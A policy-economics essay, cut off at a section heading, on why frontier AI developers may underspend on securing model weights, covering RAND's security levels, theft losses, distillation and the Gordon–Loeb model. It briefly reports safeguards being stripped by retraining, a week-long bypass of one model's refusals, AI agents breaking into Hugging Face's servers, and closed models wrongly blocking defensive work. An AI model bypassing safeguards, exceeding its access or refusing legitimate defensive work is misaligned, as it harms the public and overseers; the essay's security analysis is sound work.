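# Economic reasons frontier AI developers may underinvest in protecting model weights

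## What are model weights, and what does protecting them involve?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. The company that trains it keeps the weights in files on its servers. Anyone with a copy of the files and enough computing power can run the model. Weight theft occurs when outsiders, or insiders such as employees, copy a developer's unreleased weights without permission.

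Developers largely decide for themselves how much to spend on preventing the theft of model weights, although much of the harm from a theft could fall on other people and on national security. Economic theory gives a reason to expect too little spending when one party pays for a precaution and others share the benefit. Developers may still spend enough, because they also have a great deal to lose themselves. Whether they do depends partly on what a thief gains from the weights and what it costs to protect them.

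### What a thief obtains

Training starts from a network whose numbers produce nothing useful. The developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through it and adjusts its billions of numbers until the outputs are good. The finished weights are the product of all the data, computing and years of research into better methods that the developer paid for. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, puts the cost of developing closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps to itself) at hundreds of millions of dollars.

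A thief skips all of this, but still needs to know the model's architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together, and needs computing to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) for models of that time. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because many more engineers have to know it than have to touch the weights, and a thief may be able to infer it from the files anyway. The half-cent is only a running cost, and a thief also needs a stock of suitable chips, which a government can assemble far more easily than a lone hacker.

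A thief can also run the stolen copy without the developer's safeguards. Some of these are part of the service through which customers use the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic recently banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could do this partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. It would not see the requests of a thief who ran Claude on his own machines. Another safeguard, the model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, is in the weights themselves, but further training can weaken or erase it.

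The evidence for this comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper that whoever holds the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behavior, and that retraining can weaken the built-in protections without reducing the model's performance. The same reasoning applies to stolen weights, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states explicitly. The report adds that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that give developers reason to deploy their models safely.

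A developer cannot get a stolen copy of its weights back. Theft leaves the original file in place, so the developer may not even notice the theft, and every further copy is as good as the first. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one attempt, by the company OPAQUE, to build a lock that travels with the file, but OPAQUE's public demonstration used synthetic evidence rather than real chips. Even a finished lock of this kind would help only if the thief never reached a decrypted copy. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, found no confirmed thefts on the public record up to December 2025. Because there is no remedy after a theft, nearly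 all the useful spending has to come before it.

Model weights are easier to defend because they take up so much space. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, would fill two terabytes. Copying that file out through a connection that the hardware limits to one megabyte a second would take about 23 days, though the same connection could carry well over 100,000 words of answers every second. By contrast, an idea for a better training method can fit into a sentence, which someone can simply remember. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argues on these grounds that weights are the one asset an AI company can realistically hope to defend against the best attackers, especially since almost nobody who uses a model, inside or outside the company, needs direct access to its weights. However, the experts RAND consulted disagreed about such speed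 limits. Some thought they were an excellent tool that would hardly get in the way, while others thought they were useless and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

### RAND's five security levels

How much protection a developer needs depends on who the attacker is. To give companies and governments a common scale for security, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and 6 government information-security specialists. It compiled 38 routes by which an attacker might reach the weights, from unpatched software to bribery, and estimated with the experts how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. Each of the resulting security levels (SLs) lists the measures a developer would need against one of those classes.

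| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights on servers only, guarded data centers, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tight control over who may touch the weights, interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat program |
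| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

Confidential computing, in the SL4 row, uses chips that keep the weights in a protected area even while the model is running, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read them. SL4 and SL5 are designed mainly to defend against state attackers, meaning a government's intelligence or military hacking operation, or a group working for one.

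The levels are cumulative, and none guarantees security. RAND says an SL3 system "can likely thwart" the attackers it is designed for, but claims only that an SL5 system could plausibly be said to stop most of its attackers. Extra spending on one attack route doesn't make up for a gap in another, since excellent software security does nothing against a bribed administrator. A developer that implements only the cheaper half of a level's measures therefore can't expect half of its protection. The upper levels call for more caution because RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Their views ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would stop everybody to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

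RAND has since defined SL3 in much more detail. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, lists 262 security controls adapted from the US government's standard catalogue. They cover 31 highly feasible routes of attack by organised criminals and insiders, and RAND designed them so that a developer could put them in place step by step within six to twelve months. This timeline is a planning estimate, not a record of what a company has done. If it is even roughly right, a developer without SL3 protection has the technology it needs but lacks enough money, time or willingness.

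RAND made two claims about SL5 in 2024, and one has held up better than the other. It said that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and that implementing all of its measures would likely require help from the national security community.

RAND has since qualified the claim of impossibility. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for SL5 data centers that only run finished models, and its researchers hold that a developer could build one today with proven technologies. The data center would operate under severe constraints: limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design does not describe a working facility, and the next step is detailed design and prototyping. It also does not cover the training clusters and research environment, where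 a developer's weights are first held.

SL5 for a whole AI company remains a goal for the end of the decade. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the frontier companies, aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 for a company to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), lists what is still missing. For instance, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of their memory protection, and makers of commercial chips do not design against physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues propose the strongest staff vetting they think a private company can manage, but leave open whether it is enough or whether companies will need government help in the form of classified contracts or new legal powers. The draft therefore does not overturn RAND's second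 claim, which RAND stated only as "likely".

### What protection costs

Some of the costs would appear in any security budget. A developer at the higher levels has to buy dedicated machines for handling weights and specialised hardware for every connection to the outside. It has to hire people with experience of intelligence agencies, pay outside teams to attack its systems, and keep guards and monitoring staff on duty around the clock. For the buildings, Thiergart and colleagues start from the American government's rules for rooms in which officials handle secret intelligence. These require shielding against stray radio signals, double-door entrances that admit one person at a time, and enclosed racks for the computers that hold the weights. A company cannot add most of this quickly. Chipmakers need years to develop new security features, so a developer has to request them while the chip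 is still being designed.

Security has real direct expenses, but it may hurt developers more by slowing their research, as Brundage believes. Some employees can contribute less if they lose access to the weights, and fewer people look at any given problem if the company splits knowledge into compartments. The SL5 draft requires code that touches the most sensitive weights to pass testing and carry a digital signature before it runs, which is a heavy burden on researchers who would otherwise try several versions of a program in an afternoon. The draft also caps the data that may leave each protected site and requires staff to carry larger transfers by hand on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites.

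Experts disagree about how much time a developer would lose to security measures, and for a company in a close race this delay may matter more than the financial cost. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity most. RAND thought that well-designed interfaces, which let researchers use a model without being able to copy it, would considerably reduce the trade-off between security and productivity.

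Few published figures show what it would cost to protect model weights. In its 2024 account of the levels, RAND gives no prices and notes only that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next. Brundage puts no dollar amount on either the direct expense or the delay. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes Anthropic for giving only a vague estimate of the resources that should go to containment. There is a rough figure for the attacker's resources, since the SL5 draft assumes operations equivalent to about 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Attacks on that scale explain why the last level is so much harder than the others, but a developer can't tell from the figure what its own defense would cost.

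### Private loss and external loss

A dog owner is deciding whether to buy a better garden gate for $300. Without it, the dog will sometimes get out, which over the years will cost the owner $200 in searches and vet's bills and the neighbors $400 in damaged flowerbeds and clothes. The gate is worth buying overall because it prevents $600 of harm, but the owner doesn't buy it because he counts only his own $200.

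Economists call the neighbors' $400 an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who made the decision. In a weight theft, the private loss is the developer's own loss, including any damages it expects to pay, and the external loss is any loss to others that the developer does not compensate. If a court makes the dog owner pay for the flowerbeds, part of the external loss becomes private, and the owner has more reason to buy the gate. Secrecy can have the opposite effect. Brundage points out that if a company is hacked and the public never finds out, users and national security may suffer while the company suffers no direct financial or reputational harm.

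Several people who work on AI security believe that a gap of this kind exists. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research for *AI Security Priorities*, which calls for public investment in security measures "that individual companies cannot justify commercially". (Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers and, as the paper discloses, could profit from the recommendations.) Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want Washington to treat the security of these companies as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. For now, it is mostly a private business decision. Even the US government's new draft guidance on securing AI data centers is voluntary for private firms, according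 to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*.

An externality does not prove that anyone spends too little, though. Suppose the dog is valuable, and its escapes would cost the owner $350 instead of $200. He would then buy the gate for his own sake. The neighbors would be protected for free, and their $400 would not affect the outcome. A frontier developer may well be in this position. Its weights are the product of an enormous investment, rivals and criminals want them, and a public breach could ruin its reputation with customers. Its measures against criminals and its own employees are also the foundation of any defense against a state, since SL4 and SL5 include everything in SL3.

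A developer can always add another layer of security, but the benefit of the next layer to the company may run out well before the benefit to everyone else does. A profit-seeking developer that weighs the cost of each further measure only against its own potential losses may therefore choose less protection than is best for society. The spending gap is the difference between what the developer would choose to spend and what would be best for society. It could be large, small, or zero.

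## What does a theft cost, and who bears the cost?

The theft of a model can cost its developer money in several ways. The thief, or someone who buys from the thief, may sell access to the same model more cheaply and take some of the developer's customers. A rival company may study the copy and catch up sooner, which shortens the period in which the developer can charge extra for having the best model. The developer also has to pay investigators to find out how the thief got in, replace equipment it no longer trusts, and perhaps fight lawsuits from customers, shareholders or people whom the stolen model has harmed. If the news gets out, businesses that send the developer confidential data may wonder whether it is safe.

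Harm to people who have no dealings with the developer is harder to measure. If an attacker uses the stolen model to plan an attack that takes down a hospital's computers, the hospital also bears a cost, and it may never learn that the model was involved.

### Why the developer may lose a great deal

A frontier developer may have little to sell besides its models. Anthropic filed a prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO) in the autumn of 2026. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, the company gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI tools and has no advertising or cloud business to offset a fall in sales. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. The weights a thief would most want are therefore the ones that earn most of the revenue, and a thief who stole the next model before its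 release would have the product on which the next few quarters' sales depend.

Investors value Anthropic on the expectation that it will keep producing such models. Yeni Şafak puts its valuation at roughly $1.5 trillion, having fallen from $2 trillion in mid-August as growth slowed and cheaper models from other companies improved. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the prospectus, puts revenue over the twelve months to September at $35 billion. It also reports that prediction markets marked the company down by about 4 percent on news of its third-quarter revenue, or $60 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation. If a theft convinced investors that rivals had caught up for good, shareholders could lose far more than a few months of profit, since even a 1 percent fall would cost them $15 billion.

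Anthropic has also acted as if a theft would be expensive. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company delayed pre-training (the long first stage of training) of a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against the theft of weights and other intellectual property. It warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. A month is a long delay in this business. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) relays the company's statement that training a frontier model takes weeks or months and costs many millions of dollars. Anthropic took in about $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter. It probably would not have delayed its next flagship model to avoid a trivial loss, although its reasons may have included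 the harm a thief could do to others, or how a theft would look shortly before a share sale.

### Why the developer may lose little

A developer whose model weights are copied by a thief still has the weights and can serve all its customers as before. The cost of training is therefore a poor measure of the developer's loss. It loses some of its advantage over others, and only to the extent that somebody uses the copy to compete with it.

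It isn't easy to compete using a stolen model. The seller needs data centers full of chips, and respectable businesses would have to trust a criminal with their data and risk legal trouble. They can already buy cheaper models legally. Moonshot, a Chinese company, offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Yeni Şafak reports that on Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models' share of text traffic rose from 13 percent in April to more than half in August, yet Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic* (2026) suggests this is because companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so deeply into their systems that swapping the underlying model would not dislodge it. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks halves every six to twelve months, but the cost of switching suppliers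 doesn't fade in this way. Someone who stole a model would not get the tool, the support staff or the contracts with it.

The developer might still have to cut its prices to keep those customers. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent in September, after OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July. A price cut can reduce profit more than losing a few customers would, because it applies to everyone who stays, and serving them costs as much as before. A stolen model sold openly would add to the pressure on prices. However, lawful competition is already pushing prices down so fast (97 percent since the end of 2024, according to Morningstar figures that Yeni Şafak cites) that the stolen model's effect might be hard to notice.

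The newest weights are extremely valuable, but they lose value quickly, which also limits the developer's loss from a theft. If most revenue comes from models less than six months old, a stolen copy of today's model will be an outdated product by next year. A thief working for a government may never offer the model to the developer's customers, in which case the developer's sales may hardly change.

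Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives another reason why stolen weights may be worth less than they seem. Suppose developers keep the computing used for training at about GPT-4's level and get better results by using a hundred times as much inference, the computing a finished model does to answer each question. A thief then saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord estimates falls about fourfold each year as chips and methods improve. Starting from the $78 million that RAND cited for GPT-4, that cost would be under $20 million after one year and about $5 million after two. The thief would still have to pay the hundredfold running costs, which would far exceed the savings on training if he served as many users as the leading companies do. His chips would also run only a hundredth as many copies of the model at once.

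This depends on where the extra computing goes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars, which suggests that training costs at the frontier have risen well past the level at which Ord's scenario holds them. Developers can also use inference during training, as Ord discusses separately. They let a model think for a long time about many problems, train a new model to reach the same answers directly, and then repeat the process with the new model. Each round puts the results of that thinking into the weights. In that case the weights would be worth more to a thief than before, because he would get the benefit of the thinking without paying for it.

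Ord's argument is also much stronger for a thief who wants to sell the model to millions of people than for one who has a single important use in mind. Ord points out that a user can apply a thousand times the normal computing to a hard problem and the normal amount to everything else. Someone planning a single cyberattack doesn't need to run the model at the scale of a public service. High running costs therefore protect the developer's profits more reliably than they protect the rest of the world.

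### The leaks at Meta and Mistral

The two leaks that RAND counted are the closest available test of how much a developer loses. Neither company seems to have published an estimate of its losses, and there are reasons to think that both lost less than they might have.

Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public file-sharing network. Meta was not selling the model, so it had no paying customers to lose. It evidently didn't think its income depended on keeping the weights secret, since that July it offered the successor, Llama 2, as a free download that most businesses could use commercially.

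The French company Mistral sells access to its models. In January 2024, a compressed copy of one of them appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that it was an old model and that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mistral released a stronger model about a month later. The leak fits the argument that models go out of date before a thief can do much damage to sales.

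Neither case is much of a guide to what a theft would cost a company like Anthropic today, which earns nearly all its money from closed models and would be losing its current flagship. The leaks also came from people who had received the files legitimately, so the companies had no intruder to remove from their systems. If a state or a criminal gang broke in, the clean-up alone would probably cost more than it did in either case.

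### What other people may lose

In distillation, one company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. According to a Russian news report, *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doesn't see this as a serious commercial threat to his company. He worries far more that the new model will have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. An executive who is about to sell shares has a reason to play down commercial threats, and a thief with the actual weights gets more than a distiller does. But if Amodei means it, he believes that most of the harm from copying falls outside his company.

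According to the same report, Anthropic delayed wide access to its Mythos model by four months, from a planned date in February 2026, so it could build stronger protection against misuse. Anyone who had stolen the weights during those months would have had the model's abilities at once and without that protection.

Misuse could range from more convincing fraud to mass murder. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that people could misuse AI "to conduct cyberattacks or to design biological weapons", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It also acknowledged "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. These statements concern AI in general, not just stolen weights, and the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that long lists of risks are common in such filings.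 The warnings therefore show that Anthropic considers a catastrophe possible, but they include no estimate of its probability.

A rival government could use stolen weights in its intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories without waiting for its own companies to build an equivalent model. This would be a loss to the developer's home country and a gain to the country that stole the weights. Someone who counts everyone's interests equally would have to ask whether the world is more dangerous when two governments have the model instead of one, and the answer isn't obvious for every use. An American official deciding what to require of American companies would presumably count the loss to the United States. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues seem to take the same view, since they scored a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets as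 the most important priority.

A theft can also hurt other developers. If the thief sells the stolen model cheaply, he takes customers from all of them. He can also examine the weights for ways around the model's safeguards, some of which may work on other companies' models. If several companies use the same software or suppliers, the same break-in method may work on them too, and a developer that keeps quiet about how the thief got in leaves its competitors exposed. The experts in the study by Gekker and colleagues ranked sharing threat and incident information as the second most important priority, which suggests they think companies could learn a good deal from each other's failures.

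### What an attacker could get without stealing weights

The harm from a theft is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If a terrorist could have downloaded an equally useful model for free, the theft does not make him more dangerous, whatever he does with the stolen copy.

Open-weight models make this a serious objection. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that they trail closed models by only about four months, as Yeni Şafak reports. Their users can already remove the safeguards. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", which describes models that someone has altered so that they stop refusing requests. The security company Mindgard took a week to get round the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, according to CBS News, after which the model gave dangerous information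 about weapons and attacks. This happened without any theft. (Mindgard sells protection for AI systems, and an alarming answer isn't necessarily one that would work.)

A four-month lead can still matter. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 3 percent a year once a certain level of ability is available to anyone. If a theft makes that ability available four months early, it adds about 1 percentage point to the total risk. If an open-weight equivalent would have taken two years to arrive, the theft adds about 6 percentage points. A thief who keeps the copy private adds less risk in either case, because fewer people can misuse it.

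The four months are also an average for models in general, and may understate the gap for the abilities that make a theft dangerous. Moonshot says that its Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beats some of them at certain tasks, so the lag varies by task. A thief may also steal a model before its release. Mythos was not generally available for an extra four months. If open models need another four months to catch up after a release, a thief who took Mythos on its original release date could have been eight months ahead of them. Open-weight developers could also start to hold back their most dangerous models, which would leave thieves without a free substitute for stealing one.

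Distillation is another alternative to theft. A company that wants the abilities of a rival's model can open accounts, ask it millions of questions, and train its own model on the answers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and FBI say China-based companies are doing this to American frontier models. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese labs had made more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. OpenAI later said it had disrupted a campaign with related activity across more than 15,000 users, and attributed the core of it to people linked to Moonshot. Moonshot has denied developing its models this way. The newer allegations, that Moonshot and DeepSeek copied OpenAI's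 GPT-6 Astra, rest largely on anonymous sources.

It is unclear how much distillation can replace theft. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) presents distillation as a way to get similar abilities for a fraction of the cost and computing, and describes the effect on frontier companies' business as massive. Amodei thinks the commercial threat is minor. Both could be partly right, since a copy may be good enough to worry a frontier company's investors but not to win over its customers.

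Distillation has limits that theft does not. A distiller can learn only from the model's outputs, and working safeguards block outputs such as instructions for making a weapon. He also can't query a model that the developer hasn't released. The developer can also detect distillation and disrupt it. Anthropic told reporters that early evidence pointed to a reduction of around 90 to 99 percent in the data that distillers harvested after it introduced new safeguards, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign's start. But Tom's Hardware points out that this defense misses foreign buyers who have been purchasing logs of conversations that other people had with the models through legitimate accounts. A thief with the weights can read the model's hidden reasoning, retrain the model until it stops refusing requests, and run as many queries as his chips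 allow.

Distillation and weight theft also affect each other. Sources cited by IBTimes UK said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed Chinese labs toward OpenAI, whose defenses the labs considered looser. If that is true, copiers choose the easiest target available. As developers close off distillation, some copiers may become more interested in stealing the weights. The external loss from a theft will also rise, because the thief could have gained less through distillation.

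Wider access to a model also benefits some people, which reduces the external loss. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use advanced closed models to investigate. The models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued in a letter that month that open models help defenders find and repair weaknesses. Amodei disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought they were at least as likely to make this harder.

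These benefits apply only when the stolen model becomes widely available. If someone posts the weights on the internet, researchers, small businesses and network defenders can use them as well as criminals, but defenders get nothing if an intelligence agency steals the weights and keeps them secret. Some of the developer's losses are also gains for others. When a customer leaves for a cheaper service, the developer loses its profit on that customer, but the customer saves money. An exact calculation of the theft's cost to society would subtract such gains, though they are small compared with the cost of a catastrophe.

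### An invented example

Definite numbers are useful here, even if nobody knows the right ones. The following invented example describes a developer whose model weights have just been stolen. It does not estimate how likely the theft was.

The developer has yearly revenue of $60 billion and makes a profit of 50 cents on each dollar that its customers spend. The theft drives away 2 percent of its customers for half a year:

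$60 billion × 50% × 2% × ½ = $0.3 billion

Cleaning up and paying lawyers costs another $0.2 billion, so the private loss is $0.5 billion.

For everyone else, there is a 1 percent chance that the theft leads to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, and other harm of $2 billion:

(1% × $1 trillion) + $2 billion = $12 billion

The external loss is therefore $12 billion, 24 times the private loss. The developer bears only 4 percent of the total.

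Some of these inputs are based on published figures. thezvi gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, which is about $67 billion a year, so $60 billion is a reasonable figure for a leading developer. The half-year reflects how quickly models go out of date.

The example uses a 50 percent margin, although Anthropic's adjusted operating margin that quarter was only 11 percent, because the operating margin deducts research and other expenses that continue when a customer leaves. The relevant margin is the share of each lost dollar that the developer would have kept after paying the costs of serving that customer, chiefly computing. Even the computing costs may continue, since Anthropic has committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers regardless of how business goes, as Yeni Şafak reports. The developer loses almost the whole dollar if the freed chips stand idle,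 but it may lose very little if another customer is waiting to use them.

The remaining inputs are guesses. The 2 percent of customers and the clean-up and legal costs don't come from any study. The 1 percent chance of catastrophe should include only the risk that the theft adds to what open-weight models and distillation would have caused anyway, and nobody can estimate that from experience because there are no confirmed thefts on the public record. Even several thefts wouldn't settle the question, because if the 1 percent is right, there is still a 90 percent chance that ten thefts would cause no catastrophe. American regulators commonly value a prevented death at somewhat more than $10 million, so the $1 trillion corresponds to fewer than 100,000 deaths, and a severe pandemic would cost far more.

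The table shows how the two losses change under different assumptions. Each row differs from the original example only in the assumptions listed.

| Assumption | Private loss | External loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $0.5 billion | $12 billion |
| Margin of 80% instead of 50% | $0.7 billion | $12 billion |
| 10% of customers leave instead of 2% | $1.7 billion | $12 billion |
| Remaining customers also pay 5% less for half a year | $2.0 billion | $12 billion |
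| 10% of customers leave, for two years | $6.2 billion | $12 billion |
| The theft takes 1% off a $1.5 trillion valuation | $15 billion | $12 billion |
| No chance of catastrophe | $0.5 billion | $2 billion |
| 0.1% chance of catastrophe | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 5% chance of catastrophe | $0.5 billion | $52 billion |
| Catastrophe costs $10 trillion | $0.5 billion | $102 billion |

The external loss depends almost entirely on the catastrophe, and the estimates of its probability and cost could each be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The other $2 billion matters only if the catastrophe is very unlikely. Someone who thinks open-weight models already give attackers nearly everything they need should choose a figure close to $2 billion, which is still four times the private loss in the original example. If wider access also greatly helps defenders, even $2 billion may be too high.

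The developer's own loss depends least on its profit margin, since even a margin of 100 percent would only double the $0.3 billion of lost profit. It depends more on how many customers leave and how long they stay away. It depends most on whether the theft does lasting damage to the company's position, because shareholders would then lose years of expected profit instead of half a year's. The $0.5 billion loss in the example is only about 0.03 percent of the company's $1.5 trillion valuation, so the example assumes that a theft would barely change the valuation. If the theft reduced the valuation by 0.8 percent, the developer's owners would lose as much as everyone else combined.

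The amount of security spending that either loss would justify also depends on how much that spending reduces the chance of a theft. A court could change who bears the cost by making the developer pay for some of the harm to others.

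## How much should a developer spend on security?

The spending gap is the difference between what a developer would spend on security in its own interest and what society would want it to spend. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) provides the standard model for calculating both amounts. Its only inputs are the size of the loss, the probability of a theft without further spending, and a formula for how quickly spending reduces that probability.

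### The Gordon–Loeb model

The model describes a firm that has information to protect and some basic security already in place. Its vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack would succeed if the firm spent nothing more on security. Its loss, L, is the cost of a successful attack multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks. If a breach would cost the firm $10 million and the chance of an attack is 50 percent, L is $5 million. If v is 40 percent, the firm's expected loss without further spending, vL, is $2 million.

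The firm chooses how much more to spend, z. The breach function, S(z, v), gives the probability that an attack succeeds once the firm has spent z. Gordon and Loeb make some assumptions about the function's shape, without claiming to know it for any real firm. If the firm spends nothing more, the probability is v, and if v is zero, the probability is zero however much the firm spends. Each extra dollar lowers the probability by less than the dollar before, presumably because a sensible firm first repairs the weaknesses that are most obvious and cheapest to fix. With enough money, the firm can bring the probability as close to zero as it likes, but never all the way.

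The firm's benefit from spending z is the reduction in its expected loss, and its net benefit is what remains after it has paid for the security:

Net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The firm should keep spending as long as the next dollar reduces its expected loss by more than a dollar. The best z is the amount at which the next dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly a dollar. Economists call this the first-order condition:

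−S′(z) × L = 1

S′(z), the slope of the breach function, is the change in the probability of a successful attack for each extra dollar spent on security. It is negative because spending lowers that probability, so the minus sign makes the left-hand side positive. A larger loss L makes each reduction in probability more valuable, so the best level of spending z rises with L.

To get a number out of this, the firm needs a specific breach function. One of the simplest that Gordon and Loeb consider is:

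S = v / (αz + 1)

The constant α (alpha) measures how effective each dollar is. The slope of this function is −αv / (αz + 1)², so the first-order condition becomes:

αvL / (αz + 1)² = 1

Multiplying both sides by (αz + 1)², taking the square root and rearranging gives:

Best z = (√(αvL) − 1) / α

If αvL is 1 or less, the best z is zero. Gordon and Loeb give an example in which a firm's information is completely exposed (v = 1), L is $400,000 and α is 0.00001 per dollar. The square root of αvL is then 2, so the firm should spend $100,000, or a quarter of its expected loss.

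### The 37 percent rule

A firm should never spend more than its expected loss, because even perfect security could not save it more than that. Gordon and Loeb found a much lower limit for two families of breach function. The first includes the function above and versions that raise (αz + 1) to a higher power. In the second, S is v raised to the power αz + 1, so every dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk. In both families, the best z is always less than 1/e (about 37 percent) of the expected loss. For the function above, the limit is 25 percent.

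Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds for every breach function that meets their assumptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it doesn't. Suppose a firm has an expected loss of $250 million and could buy complete protection for the same amount, with the probability of a breach falling along this curve:

S = v × (1 − z/250)², with z in millions of dollars

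The first-order condition is then 2 × (1 − z/250) = 1, so the firm should spend $125 million, half of its expected loss. This curve breaks two of Gordon and Loeb's technical conditions, because the probability reaches zero and the curve isn't smooth enough there. Willemson solves the first problem by replacing the far end of the curve with a tail that never reaches zero. The tail starts beyond the best z and doesn't affect it. Willemson solves the second by using powers slightly above 2, which bring the best z as close to 50 percent of the expected loss as desired.

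Willemson also argues that the smoothness condition has no economic justification. Without it, the power can fall from 2 towards 1, and the best level of spending, z, can approach 100 percent of the expected loss. With a power of exactly 1, every dollar would reduce the probability of a breach by the same amount until no risk remained, so the firm would buy complete protection whenever that cost less than the expected loss.

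Gordon and Loeb accept these exceptions in a later paper, *Investing in Cybersecurity*. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), the mathematicians Baryshnikov and Lelarge independently found a condition under which the 37 percent rule holds. The breach function S has to be log-convex in z, which means that each additional dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

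The rule follows from this condition in a few steps. Let p be the probability of a successful attack once the firm has spent the best z. By the first-order condition, the next dollar would lower the probability by 1/L, which is a fraction 1/(pL) of the remaining risk. If the function is log-convex, every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction. Together, the z dollars must therefore have reduced the probability from v to at most:

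p ≤ v × e^(−x), where x = z/(pL)

The firm's spending as a share of its expected loss is z/(vL) = x × p/v, which is at most x × e^(−x). This bound is largest when x = 1, where it equals 1/e, so the firm spends no more than about 37% of its expected loss.

Model weights may not meet the condition. If a house has three unlocked doors, locking the first does little to stop a burglar, while locking the last removes most of the risk. The routes of attack that RAND lists work somewhat like these doors. The last few measures in a package may therefore remove a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the first few did. If so, a developer could sensibly spend more than 37 percent of its expected loss on security, even considering only its own interests.

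### Adding other people's losses

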